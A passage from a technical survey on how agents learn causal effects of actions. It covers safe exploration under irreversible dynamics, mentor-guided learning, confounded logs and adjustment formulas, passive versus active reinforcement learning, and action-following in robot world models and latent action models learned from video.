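Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, address part of this by limiting the chance of any failure during the whole task, rather than only at each step. A 1% risk on each of 100 independent steps adds up to a 63% chance of at least one failure. In their main example, a free-flying space robot grasps a payload of unknown mass. It first makes movements that are safe for every payload it still considers plausible, learns from them how the payload behaves, and sets off for its goal only when it can get there safely. Instead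 of a known limit on how fast the dynamics vary, the method relies on a starting region where a known controller keeps the robot safe, and on data the robot's designers have already gathered from related systems or simulations, which spares the robot some dangerous trials.

In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Yip and Herbert (2026) have an agent learn the boundary of the safe region as it moves. Its motion is partly random, as when a rover skids on an unfamiliar surface. They also apply the method to robots that push unknown objects around.

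An agent learns nothing from gentle trials about an effect that begins abruptly. Suppose a robot pushes a glass across a table one centimetre at a time, and the thirtieth push sends it over the edge. A robot that extrapolated from the first 29 pushes would predict that the thirtieth would move the glass another centimetre. It could predict the fall if it saw the edge and knew that objects fall off edges, but it would not have learned that from the pushes. Brogat-Motte and colleagues leave abrupt dynamics to future work. They also note that operators can often reset a batch chemical reactor only in its early phases, before irreversible reactions occur, so trials in those phases reveal little about the later phase, where mistakes are permanent.

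### When no first trial is safe

Without such assumptions, no method can reliably avoid ruin. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Swapping the outcomes gives a second world that looks the same until the agent acts, so any rule for choosing the first action has at least an even chance of leading to ruin in one of the two worlds.

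Refusing every irreversible action isn't a solution either. In Loxley and Sommer's task, the floor was the better place to be, and a robot that never drove off the platform would have incurred a penalty of 100 instead of 2.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove more generally that an agent can never permanently give up on any course of action if it is guaranteed to end up acting optimally, from wherever it then is, in any environment that a computer could simulate. If it tried something n times and then stopped, there would be a possible environment, identical so far, in which the next attempt brings the maximum reward forever, and the agent would miss it.

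If one of those courses of action destroys the agent with probability ε each time, its chance of surviving n attempts is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this is 37% after 1,000 attempts and about 0.005% after 10,000. The theorem says that, with probability 1, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", which means that it no longer has any real opportunity to destroy itself. (The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal rewards forever.)

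As a child, one of the three wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. Not trying was sensible, but it meant that he couldn't meet this standard of optimality.

The theorem is a reason to doubt the standard more than a reason to avoid exploring. An agent that weighs possible worlds by their probability can decide to stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, while another gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 per step from then on. The agent thinks it 50% likely that the date never comes. Trying the second action on the first step is worthwhile because it has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it puts the chance that the date will ever come at less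 than 1%, and the expected gain from trying again is smaller than the reward it would give up.

### Leaving the dangerous trials to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. Instead, it sometimes lets a mentor choose the actions and learns from the results. The more information it expects to gain this way, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to hand over control.

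Mentee's guarantee assumes that the mentor chooses actions based on the same history the agent has. A human mentor may see things that the agent can't, as the reservoir operator saw the river. The mentor's actions would then be confounded, and the agent could misjudge their effects even though it recorded every action.

Plaut and colleagues have the agent ask for help only in unfamiliar situations. The mentor shows what it would do, and the agent may later reuse that action in similar states. Write μ(s,a) for the chance of avoiding a catastrophe when taking action a in state s, and m(s) for the mentor's action there. The assumption is that

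|μ(s,m(s)) − μ(s,m(s'))| ≤ L · ‖s − s'‖,

so an action borrowed from state s' is at most slightly more dangerous in a nearby state s. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should usually suit a 3.1 mm spot too. Without this assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even with a mentor.

With it, both the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help approach zero, though this can take a very long time. If n numbers describe a state, the number of requests over T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). Ignoring constant factors, over a million steps the agent would ask for help on about 3% of them for n = 1 and about 53% for n = 10.

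An agent that learns from a mentor learns how to behave. If the mentor never takes the fatal action, it provides no data on what that action does, so p(s'|s,do(a)) remains unknown for that action. The agent can still control its surroundings well, because it doesn't need to know this distribution if it never takes the action. The mentor's caution must have a source, though, such as an earlier accident, a test on something expendable or an understanding of the mechanism.

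### How much freedom a curious agent needs

The weak claim that learning the effects of actions requires intervention does not imply that a curious agent must be free to alter the world as it likes. The claim is compatible with someone else intervening, and with the agent trying only some actions or trying them at less than full strength.

A robot could learn how a reservoir's water level responds to a valve by opening the valve slightly, though this would require more data. It could pump the water back and repeat the trial, or use records from an identical valve elsewhere. These methods would be enough for everyday control, but they wouldn't show whether fully opening the valve would wash away the bank, unless the damage builds up gradually or someone has already lost a bank that way.

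An agent with a fixed goal has even less need to try everything, because that goal may never require it to know what the most dangerous controls do.

Irreversible trials are also worth less to the agent than their information gain suggests. When the robot drives off the platform, it learns what driving off does, but it can never return to the platform to use that knowledge. Predicted information gain still counts this knowledge as much as knowledge of any other action's effects. Unless similar platforms lie ahead, curiosity alone gives the robot no practical reason to drive off. The result could still be valuable to another robot on the same kind of platform, which could read the record and stay where it is.

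## Learning from records that include the actions taken

A record of another agent's actions and their results isn't always enough to show what those actions do. The reservoir operator's logbook listed both, but the effect of her valve still couldn't be determined from it. The record also needs to include the conditions she responded to, and times when she acted differently under the same conditions.

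### Adjusting for what the operator saw

Suppose the operator had also written down whether the river was high (U = 1) or low (U = 0), and that nothing else influenced both the valve and the reservoir. Setting the valve doesn't change the river, so P(u|do(a)) = P(u). And among days with the same river level, her choice of valve setting tells us nothing more about what fills the reservoir, so P(Y|do(a),u) = P(Y|a,u). Averaging over the river levels gives

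P(Y|do(A=a)) = Σ_u P(u|do(a)) · P(Y|do(a),u) = Σ_u P(u) · P(Y|a,u).

This is the earlier formula for acting, and the robot can now estimate every term on its right-hand side from the log. Statisticians call this calculation *back-door adjustment*. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, the misleading path from the valve to the reservoir first runs backwards along the arrow from the river to the valve. Comparing only days with the same river level blocks that path.

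The table shows what 1,000 days of the fuller log would contain under each model.

| River | Valve | Days | Days full, valve model | Days full, river model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | open | 450 | 405 | 450 |
| low | open | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| high | closed | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| low | closed | 450 | 45 | 0 |

Without the river column, both models give a full reservoir on 450 of the 500 open-valve days. After adjusting for the river, the chance of a full reservoir under do(A=1) is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9 in the valve model and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 in the river model. The robot gets the right answer in both cases without touching the valve, provided that the river was the only common influence on the valve and the reservoir.

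### When the operator never deviates

Now suppose the operator follows the river exactly, opening the valve on every high day and closing it on every low day. In the log, the reservoir is full on 90% of high days and 10% of low days. The log contains no day with an open valve and a low river, so P(Y=1|A=1,U=0) could be any number x from 0 to 1. The adjustment gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5x, which lies between 0.45 and 0.95. Manski's bounds gave the same range for the original logbook, so recording the river has not narrowed the robot's estimate.

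The log lacks *coverage* because it does not contain every action of interest in every relevant state. Even a log that does may have too few examples of some combinations to be useful. The robot needs about 25 low-river days with an open valve to estimate x with a standard error of at most 0.1. The log will contain that many after about 500 days if the operator opens the valve on one low-river day in ten, but only after about 137 years if she opens it on one in a thousand.

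Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, restores coverage by having demonstrators sometimes act at random. If π is the expert's policy and ζ a random choice that ignores the situation, the demonstrator follows

P(a|s) = (1 − σ) · π(a|s) + σ · ζ(a).

With σ = 0.2, an operator who otherwise followed the river exactly would decide by coin toss on a fifth of mornings. She would therefore open the valve on 90% of high days and 10% of low days, as the original operator did.

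In three simulated tasks that required several agents to coordinate, Ghosh found that errors in the recovered causal structure fell steadily as σ rose. Across 1,240 trained models, those with a more accurate causal graph also made better predictions, but this association disappeared among models trained on data with the same σ. A model with no graph did equally well on the same data, so most of the benefit came from the random actions. The graph helped mainly when agents saw only part of the situation or when the layout was new.

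Ghosh assumes that the agents' hidden intentions affect the next state only through their recorded actions. The river breaks this assumption because it may fill the reservoir directly. Random actions would therefore be enough at the reservoir only if the log also recorded the river or marked the mornings when a coin toss decided the action.

Two other methods can sometimes work when the hidden condition is missing from the log. The first uses an *instrument*, which is something that changes the action, shares no hidden cause with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the action. The coin-toss prescription in the earlier clinic example is an instrument. It raised uptake of the useless treatment from half the patients to all of them, but recovery stayed at 60%, so we can correctly infer that the treatment did nothing for the patients whose choice the prescription changed. The second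 method, *front-door adjustment*, uses a recorded step between action and outcome, such as the flow in the pipe behind the valve. The action must affect the outcome only through that step, no hidden factor may influence both the step and the action or both the step and the outcome, and the flow must vary somewhat at each valve setting.

### Two learners with the same experience

Even a log with no hidden factors can be hard to learn from. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a software version of the experiment in which one kitten walked and the other rode. For each of 57 Atari games, they trained a pair of neural networks to estimate the future score from each possible action. The active network played the game, mostly choosing the action with its highest estimate. Both networks learned from that play, using the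 same batches of data in the same order. Unlike the riding kitten, the passive network received the active one's actions as well as its observations.

The passive network still generally failed to learn to play well. After 100 million steps, the two networks rated different actions highest in more than 75% of the situations that came up, on average across the games. Their estimates tended to agree for actions the active network usually took, but less so for others.

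Errors about rarely recorded actions matter because they can lead a learner to choose an action it has overestimated. Suppose a familiar action is worth 0.7 and ten rarely recorded actions are worth 0.5 each. If the estimates for those ten have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, at least one will look better than the familiar action about 82% of the time, and the learner will choose it. An active learner then gets a worse result than it expected and corrects the estimate, while a passive learner never gets the result that would reveal the error.

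Ostrovski and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. The gap narrowed substantially when the active network acted at random more often. It changed little when the game sometimes ignored a command and repeated the previous one, which adds randomness but no new choices. The gap also remained in most games when the passive network received the same learning targets as the active one. But when the passive network learned to copy the active network's estimates directly, the gap shrank greatly and in some games disappeared.

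In another experiment, the researchers copied a trained network, froze the original and trained the copy on games that the original continued to play. The copy played well at first but quickly got worse in all except the easiest games. The data came from the same policy the copy had started with, so an unfamiliar policy can't explain the decline. The data contained too few examples of the actions the copy was now misjudging. When both networks played and the passive network learned from a mixture of their games, including 10–20% of its own data considerably reduced the performance gap between them, and including 50% eliminated it.

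Ostrovski and colleagues concluded that learning to act mostly requires some experience of one's own, unless strong constraints on the learner take its place. This result is now mainly of historical interest, because such constraints have become standard in *offline reinforcement learning*, the learning of a policy from a fixed set of records. Its methods keep the policy close to well-covered actions or lower the estimated value of poorly covered ones. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey by Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), describes methods that apply similar caution to learned models of the environment. Ostrovski and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2021 that others had trained strong players from recordings of all 200 million steps of a game, whereas their own passive network could draw on only the latest million at any time.

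The later methods support the explanation more than the conclusion. Passive learners can act well if their designers account for gaps in what the records cover. But like an agent that copies a cautious mentor, they never learn the effects of the actions they avoid.

### Why a world model can ignore the command

Many roboticists try to train a world model, which takes a camera image and a command and generates video of what would happen. They often train it on recordings of skilled people operating a robot arm. Suppose the operator always reaches for the cup. If the cup is on the left, the arm goes left, and a model can predict this from the image alone. When a planner later gives the model a command to move the arm right, the model may still show it going left and picking up the cup.

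*AnyGoal* (2026) describes this as action-conditioned prediction turning into behaviour prediction. If T(s'|s,a) is the true transition probability and π the demonstrator's policy, the recordings show

T^π(s'|s) = Σ_a T(s'|s,a) · π(a|s).

When the demonstrator nearly always takes the same action in a given state, T^π is almost the same as T for that action. A model that has learned only T^π therefore fits the recordings as well as one that has learned T. Wang and colleagues point out that a skilled demonstrator chooses actions that already suit the scene and the goal, so the scene predicts both the action and the outcome.

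Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, measure how much a model uses the action by how much knowing the action improves its predictions. They prove that this improvement can't exceed the conditional mutual information I(A;S'|S), the information the true next state carries about the action once the current state is known.

We can calculate this limit for the reservoir under the valve model, with the river level as the current state. In each row below, the operator departs from her habit equally often whether the river is high or low.

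| Share of days on which she follows the river | I(A;S'\|S), in nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.017 |
| 90% | 0.146 |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 0.368 |

The valve works equally well in every row. But if the operator always sets it according to the river, using the valve setting doesn't improve a model's predictions on her log, no matter how large the model or how long the log.

The theorem concerns predictions for the same mix of states and actions that sets the limit. It doesn't rule out that a model trained on narrow data could correctly predict the results of unusual commands, given suitable assumptions about the mechanism. Bateman and colleagues likewise say that a model needs data on the actions involved to make reliable predictions for new behaviour, unless it has some built-in basis for extrapolating.

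The training method can add to the problem. In some systems, one network turns the real future into a compact code and another learns to predict that code. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) points out that the future used as a target already contains the effect of the action, so the system can learn to match the target without using the command. A typical video model also averages its error over the whole picture. Static background fills most of the frame, so errors in the small area where a gripper touches an object have little influence on training.

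### Testing whether a model follows commands

Realistic video and low prediction error on more recordings of the same demonstrators are both poor evidence that a model has used the commands. Wang and colleagues recommend starting several predictions from the same state, changing one action and comparing each prediction with what really happens. Evaluators should also hide the commands, shuffle them or supply wrong ones. If the model predicts real recordings just as well with shuffled commands, it isn't using them.

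An early test, *ACT-Bench* (2024), gave driving models instructions and checked whether the generated drive followed them. Vista, a leading model, followed the instructions 30.72% of the time, compared with 44.11% for the benchmark's own model, Terra. *MiraBench* (2026) tests for what it calls optimism bias by giving a model commands that should cause failure and checking whether the model shows success anyway.

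Co, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldSimProbe*, tested six robot world models on more than 18,000 cases, using physics simulators to establish what should have happened. Three of their five tests concern the movement of the robot:

- Local changes: the researchers alter a successful command sequence slightly and then more strongly. If the small change has 30% as much effect as the large one in the simulator, it should have 30% as much in the model. A model in which it has 15% as much gets half marks.
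- Commands from another task: the model receives a sequence that makes physical sense in the scene but has nothing to do with the task there. The score compares the movement of the arm with the simulator's, and a video in which the arm stays still scores zero.
- Different operators: the commands come from several people and from partly trained programs, including failed attempts. A model does badly if it smooths these into a standard expert movement.

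The other two tests concern the robot's surroundings. In one, the arm moves without touching an object, so the object should stay where it is. Co and colleagues focused on this case because models rarely missed real contact but often showed contact where there was none. The last test checks whether the model shows the right kind of interaction, such as a push instead of a pull.

*WorldSimProbe* found that models became less faithful as commands moved away from the usual ones for a task. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports scores out of 100 on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. The open-source model Ctrl-World scored 61.7 on commands from another task and 50.4 on different operators, while PrimeSim itself scored 67.9 and 72.3. So current models respond to commands, and some handle unusual ones much better than others. Both models scored lower on the kind of interaction, with 25.0 for Ctrl-World and 37.1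 for PrimeSim. A planner could trust these models more about where the arm will go than about what will happen to the object it touches.

### Language model agents that learn from logs

Language model agents often use software tools, and their logs can mislead them in the same way. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2027) give the example of a shop where a payment update is usually followed by a shipment. An agent may learn this sequence accurately and still mispredict what happens if the agent itself changes the payment record, because a hidden factor may influence both the payment update and the shipment.

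Their *interventional risk gap* theorem puts a minimum on the resulting error. When an agent acts, the expected squared error of any prediction is the unavoidable variance of the outcome plus the squared distance between the prediction and the true average under intervention. A model that fits the observations perfectly predicts the observed average instead, so its excess error is at least

(average under intervention − average under observation)².

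In the river model, a robot that relied on the original logbook would predict 0.9 for an open valve when the true average is 0.5. Its expected squared error would be 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41.

Song and Cai first checked the theorem in a synthetic system where they could control the strength of the hidden influence. As they raised it from 0 to 1, the observational model's mean squared error rose from 0.043 to 16.309, while the error of a model with the true causal structure stayed at about 0.040. The difference between the two errors also grew with the number of steps predicted, from 1.259 to 4.764.

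The results for real language model agents are less clear. The table shows how often agents succeeded with no world model, with one learned from sequences of events, and with Song and Cai's method, which predicts the effects of new actions from consistent responses to actions already executed.

| Tasks | No world model | Sequence model | Song and Cai's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 41.8% | 37.3% | 49.6% |
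| Retail service | 38.1% | 33.3% | 54.9% |
| Airline service | 18.2% | 33.3% | 39.1% |

On two of the three sets of tasks, using the sequence model was worse than using no model. But agents that received the true causal structure succeeded on only 42.5% of the household tasks, so correct causal information wasn't enough. In a separate test, highlighting the current goal raised success from 45% to 75% without changing the causal structure. Some of the improvement in the table may therefore come from how the method presents information to the agent. Song and Cai advise treating these comparisons as diagnostic.

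Their method also depends on how often the agent tries each action. Suppose there are ten true causal links between tools, and that an agent tries the relevant action on half of its opportunities and detects half of the responses. By their formula, 22 opportunities per link are enough to find all ten with 95% probability. If the agent tries the action on only one opportunity in 20, the formula gives 212. This guarantee limits only the risk of missing true links. The theoretical version of the method accepts a link after a single apparent response, so it could also accept false ones.

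### Reweighting old data and collecting new data

One way to make a video model use commands is to change how it is trained while keeping the same recordings. *CAER* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the model predict each video with and without the command. It gives errors more weight where the two predictions differ and less weight elsewhere, keeping the average weight the same. It also trains the model without the command 10% of the time so that the comparison is meaningful.

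With the same data and number of training steps, this raised overall benchmark scores on all four kinds of task tested, for example from 57.66 to 61.79 on LIBERO and from 62.35 to 63.13 on a two-armed robot benchmark called RoboTwin. Those scores include picture quality, and results were mixed on the measures closest to following commands. Movement accuracy rose from 0.811 to 0.848 on LIBERO but fell from 0.278 to 0.261 on RoboTwin, and one measure of how well videos followed a requested camera path fell from 0.621 to 0.547.

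The difference between Fang and colleagues' two predictions measures what the command adds to the model's predictions for the recorded data. They acknowledge that this isn't an interventional effect. If the demonstrator's action always followed from the scene, the command would add nothing, and the reweighting would have no difference to use. The method can only help a model use variation that is already in the recordings.

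Other researchers therefore change the data. For each task, *World Action Planner* (2026) replays 40 clean demonstrations, 40 with a little random noise in the commands, and 20 with twice as much noise. It reports better predictions for new command sequences. According to *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), several systems add exploratory or corrective trials for the same purpose.

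Bateman and colleagues choose the extra trials more deliberately. Their robot gets a reward of

ln q(a|s,s') − ln β(a|s),

where β is how often the existing data contain action a in state s, and q is how probable that action looks once the result is known. If half of the recorded actions open a valve and a full reservoir makes it 90% likely that the valve was open, opening it and getting a full reservoir earns ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.588. A valve that did nothing would earn zero. A second term in the reward sends the robot towards states that the data cover poorly, and the researchers recalculate both terms as the data grow.

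In a simulated manipulation task, a model trained on 500 episodes collected this way and 3,000 demonstrations predicted the effect of commands on the gripper as well as one trained on 300,000 expert episodes. Choosing the trials well therefore cut the amount of data by a factor of about 85. But the model trained on expert episodes did equally well without any specially chosen episodes, which counts against the strong claim for this task. The 500 chosen episodes don't support the claim either. They are useful because they fill gaps in the dataset rather than correct a particular model's errors, so another model could learn from the same files.

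The weak claim is better supported, because the expert episodes could teach a model about other commands only to the extent that the experts' actions varied. If every expert had always done the same thing in the same state, the 300,000 episodes would have contained no examples of the alternatives, and the model would have needed assumptions about how the arm works to predict their effects.

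## Learning from video in which the actions are not recorded

There is far more video of people doing things than logs of their actions. A cooking video shows a hand turning a tap but not the nerve signals that moved the hand, and a video of somebody playing a game rarely comes with a record of the key presses. The reservoir operator's original logbook left out the river, but it did list what she did to the valve. A learner that has only video must work out both what the actions were and what they caused.

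### A television and an unseen viewer

*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) gives the example of a video of a television whose channel changes now and then. The video looks the same whether the set is broken and changes channel by itself or someone off camera is using a remote control.

Suppose a TV channel changes in half of all minutes, and a viewer presses the remote's button in half of all minutes. Both rates are consistent with a remote that works perfectly, so that the channel changes whenever she presses the button and never otherwise. They are also consistent with the channel changing in 75% of the minutes when she presses and 25% of those when she doesn't, since 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5. The button may also do nothing, in which case the channel changes half the time whether or not she presses it.

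Schur uses the first two possibilities to prove that video of a single demonstrator does not, in general, determine the hidden actions or their effects. The video shows only the average effect of the actions, weighted by how often the demonstrator takes each one. A log that includes the actions would at least show the weights, but the video leaves both the weights and the effects unknown. Pressing the button could change the chance of a new channel by anything from 0 to 1, and more video would only confirm the 50% figure.

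### What a second viewer reveals

Now suppose there are two viewers with identical sets, and the learner knows which video came from which home. The channel changes in 30% of minutes in the first home and 60% in the second. Each viewer e has their own policy π_e, but both sets respond to the button in the same way, so

p(s'|s,e) = Σ_a π_e(a|s) · p(s'|s,a).

Several explanations still fit, including these three.

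| Chance of a change if the viewer presses | Chance if the viewer doesn't press | How often the first viewer presses | How often the second viewer presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | never | always |

The videos do rule out a button that does nothing. Each home's rate is an average of the two chances in the first two columns, so those chances must differ by at least 0.3. Manski's bounds for the reservoir always included zero, but the learner can exclude it here because it assumes that the viewers affect their sets only through what they press. As Schur notes, this assumption makes a viewer's identity similar to an instrument. If the difference between the homes arises because the second viewer has a faultier set, it gives no information about the button.

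Schur's main theorem assumes that the learner knows how many actions there are and has at least as many demonstrators, that no action's effect is a mixture of the other actions' effects, and that the demonstrators' policies are diverse enough. Under these conditions, the correct explanation is the one in which the actions' effects span the smallest volume. With two actions and two outcomes, the squared volume is the squared difference between the first two columns, which is 1, 0.56 and 0.09 for the three rows. The learner should therefore choose the last row, which has the smallest effect that can account for the difference between the homes.

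### How different the viewers must be

The last row is right only if one viewer never presses and the other always does. To see whether the theorem really requires such extreme viewers, we can work through its definition of diversity. Write each demonstrator's policy in a given state as a list of k probabilities, one per action. Schur requires that sums of these lists, with non-negative weights, can produce every x in the set

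C_k = {x : x₁ + … + x_k ≥ √(k−1) · ‖x‖},

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. (A second condition concerns the boundary of this set and adds nothing when k is 2.) For two actions, squaring both sides gives 2·x₁·x₂ ≥ 0, so C_2 contains every pair of non-negative numbers. That includes (1,0) and (0,1). A weighted sum of policies can equal (1,0) only if one of them already puts all its probability on the first action. So with two actions, the theorem does need one viewer who always presses and one who never does.

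With three actions, no demonstrator has to take only one action. Six demonstrators are enough if each avoids one action and splits their choices 70:30 between the other two, with one demonstrator for each of the six possible arrangements. But for any number of actions, C_k contains points in which one entry is zero and the others are equal, so for each action, at least one demonstrator must never take it.

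This requirement is less demanding than it sounds, because it applies separately in each state. One viewer might always change channel when the adverts start and another might never do so, even if they behave alike during films. The estimate is also only slightly off when the requirement is nearly met. Suppose the remote always works, so the true effect is 1. If the viewers press 5% and 95% of the time, the smallest-volume rule estimates an effect of 0.9. But if they press 30% and 60% of the time, as in the first row of the table, it estimates 0.3.

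Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't name the actions. The learner knows that one hidden action makes a change more likely, but not which hidden action corresponds to pressing the button. The learner's own labels for the actions could also be swapped from one state to the next. Schur shows that this can't happen if the actions' effects vary smoothly and always remain distinct, and the states form one connected whole. A few labelled actions are then enough to name the actions in every state. The paper proposes a way to train neural networks on this principle but reports no experiments with it.

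### How a latent action model works

Most practical systems ignore who made the video. They look for a *latent action*, a variable inferred from video to stand for an action that was not recorded. Dominik Schmidt and Minqi Jiang introduced a widely used version called LAPO in 2023. It has three stages:

1. An *inverse model* takes two successive frames and produces a code for what changed. A *forward model* takes the first frame and the code and predicts the second frame. The two train together to make the prediction as accurate as possible.
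2. The inverse model then assigns a code to every step of the video, and a policy learns to predict the demonstrator's next code from the current frame.
3. A small set of recordings that include real actions trains a decoder, which translates codes into commands.

A designer who wants to build a world model instead of a policy can keep the forward model. *CLAW* (2026) describes replacing the action a in p(s'|s,a) with a latent action z inferred from the video.

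The code usually has to be small. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels takes about 98,000 bits, while two bits are enough to identify which of four moves a player made. If the code could hold a whole image, the inverse model could copy the second frame into it and the forward model could copy the frame out. The predictions would then be perfect without the codes representing actions.

*On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) examines when the codes match the real actions. A given action in a given state should always produce the same code, that code should be the same in every state, and no two actions should share a code. A model can easily fail the second condition, for example by using code 1 for "left" and code 2 for "right" in one room and the reverse in another. Its predictions would be just as accurate, because the forward model's input includes which room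 the agent is in.

Lachapelle proves that unlimited video is enough to pass all three tests if the training also penalises uncertain codes and the following conditions hold:

- The next frame depends only on the current frame and the action, with no randomness, and varies continuously with the current frame.
- Different actions in the same state always lead to different next frames.
- The states in which demonstrators take any given action form a single connected region.
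- For any two actions, there are some states in which demonstrators take both.

The last two conditions prevent shortcuts. If the drivers in the videos turn left only at one junction and right only at another, a model can use one code for "turn" and infer the direction from the junction. If they turn left in two separate places with no cases in between, the code for "left" can differ between the two. Within a connected region the code has to stay the same, because the inverse model isn't allowed to switch codes between neighbouring cases.

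The method fails if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, just as learning from a log fails when the log lacks coverage. The forward model can then predict the next frame from the current one without using the code.

This positive result is consistent with Schur's negative one because Lachapelle assumes that nothing happens at random. Under that assumption, if the same screen is sometimes followed by a new channel and sometimes not, there must be at least two actions. This rules out the broken television, because the method would infer a nonexistent action to explain the fault.

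### Movement that has nothing to do with the agent

Real video contains many changes that the person or robot in it didn't cause. Suppose a robot's movement changes 200 pixels and a crowd passing behind it changes 2,000, with each pixel changing by the same amount. If the code has room for only one of them, describing the crowd removes ten times as much prediction error as describing the robot's movement. Liu and colleagues, whose work on an agent's sphere of influence came up earlier, could identify such distractors by having the agent act at random for a while, but a learner with only the video can't do this.

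In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They recorded 5,000 runs of each of four simulated bodies (a cheetah, a walker, a hopper and a humanoid) with videos playing in the background, a shaking camera and changes in the body's colour. A score of 1 meant that a method did as well as a policy that had learned by imitation from the same runs with every action recorded.

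With distractors, LAPO did worse than imitating the few runs whose actions were available. Nikulin and colleagues then changed the method so that the inverse model compared frames up to ten steps apart, the code grew from 128 numbers to 8,192, and the forward model no longer had to reproduce every pixel. The error of a simple linear predictor of the real actions from the codes fell to about an eighth of what it had been. But the policies' performance at most doubled, and was still only slightly better than that of plain imitation. The codes now contained the real actions along with much of what was happening in the background, so a policy trained to predict them was mostly being trained to predict the background.

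Labels helped much more when Nikulin and colleagues used them earlier. LAPO already needs some real actions for the decoder in its last stage. The researchers used the same labels in the first stage as well, by requiring that the real action be easy to read off the code. With labels for about 2.5% of the data, this raised performance about fourfold, to a score of 0.44, a little under half of what complete labels would give.

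In *Segment to Focus*, Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026) instead mark the agent with a box in the first frame, and an off-the-shelf program, SAM 2.1, picks out the agent's pixels in the rest of the video. The forward model still receives the whole picture, but only errors on those pixels count, so describing the crowd no longer improves the score. The table gives results as a share of the performance of the expert who produced the recordings. The movement tasks use the same four bodies, and the manipulation tasks use a simulated robot arm.

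| Method | Movement, plain | Movement, distractors | Manipulation, plain | Manipulation, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 24% | 8% | 85% | 64% |
| LAPO with the agent marked | 49% | 36% | 83% | 83% |
| Nikulin and colleagues' method with labels | 61% | 57% | 73% | 78% |

Marking the agent removed the harm from distractors in the manipulation tasks and much of it in the movement tasks. In the manipulation tasks, the decoder also needed only about 2,000 labelled actions to nearly reach its best performance. For the movement tasks, using labels during the first stage still worked better. Fechner and colleagues suggest that this is because the resulting codes work better when the agent strays from the situations in the recordings, which matters more in long runs. Their distractors were milder than those of Nikulin and colleagues, with four background videos for the movement tasks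 instead of 60, so the scores in the two papers aren't comparable.

The box in the first frame is a modest causal assumption: a person has told the learner which part of the picture the actions control. The learner could not have worked this out from a video in which the crowd moves as much as the robot. It also cannot use the mask to distinguish the robot taking a step from the robot being shoved, since both change the same pixels.

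### How much labelled data large systems needed

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a network at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each video and trained the network to predict an abstract description of the missing parts, without any information about actions. They then froze this network and trained a second one to predict the description of the next frame from the previous frames, the position of a robot's gripper and the action. For this second stage they used less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public collection of robot data.

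The system then picked up and placed objects with robot arms in two laboratories. It received an image of the desired result and used its model to plan actions that would produce that result. Assran and colleagues call the 62 hours "unlabeled", but the recordings must have included the robot's actions, because the second network takes them as input.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a single model that learned the video game Minecraft from video both with and without recorded actions. The model receives the mouse and keyboard actions for frames that have them, and a learned placeholder for the rest. It can therefore use all the video to learn how the game's world looks and behaves, and the video with recorded actions to learn how that world responds to particular keys. The paper reports that a small amount of video with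 recorded actions was enough for the model to follow commands and generalise well.

Hafner and colleagues also guard against confounding by the player's current task, such as collecting wood. The model needs information about the task to learn a policy. But if the part that predicts the future also received that information, it could predict that a tree will fall because the task is to collect wood, whichever key the agent presses. They therefore withhold the task from that part, so that the task can affect the predicted future only through the actions.

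Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to learn to do it purely from recordings. It used a hundredth as much data as VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent. Much of its skill came from practising inside its own model, which the section on simulation covers. Its success is strong evidence that an agent can learn a long and complicated task without acting in the real environment. But the policy first learned by predicting the players' recorded actions, so the result doesn't show that video alone is enough.

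More recent systems use action labels even later in training. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) describes a world model trained only on natural video, with latent actions in place of real ones. A small controller then learned to translate known actions into latent ones, which let the model plan robot manipulation and navigation almost as well as models trained on labelled data from those tasks. *OneLA* (2026) likewise learns latent actions from unlabelled video, then connects one shared world model to the commands of several domains.

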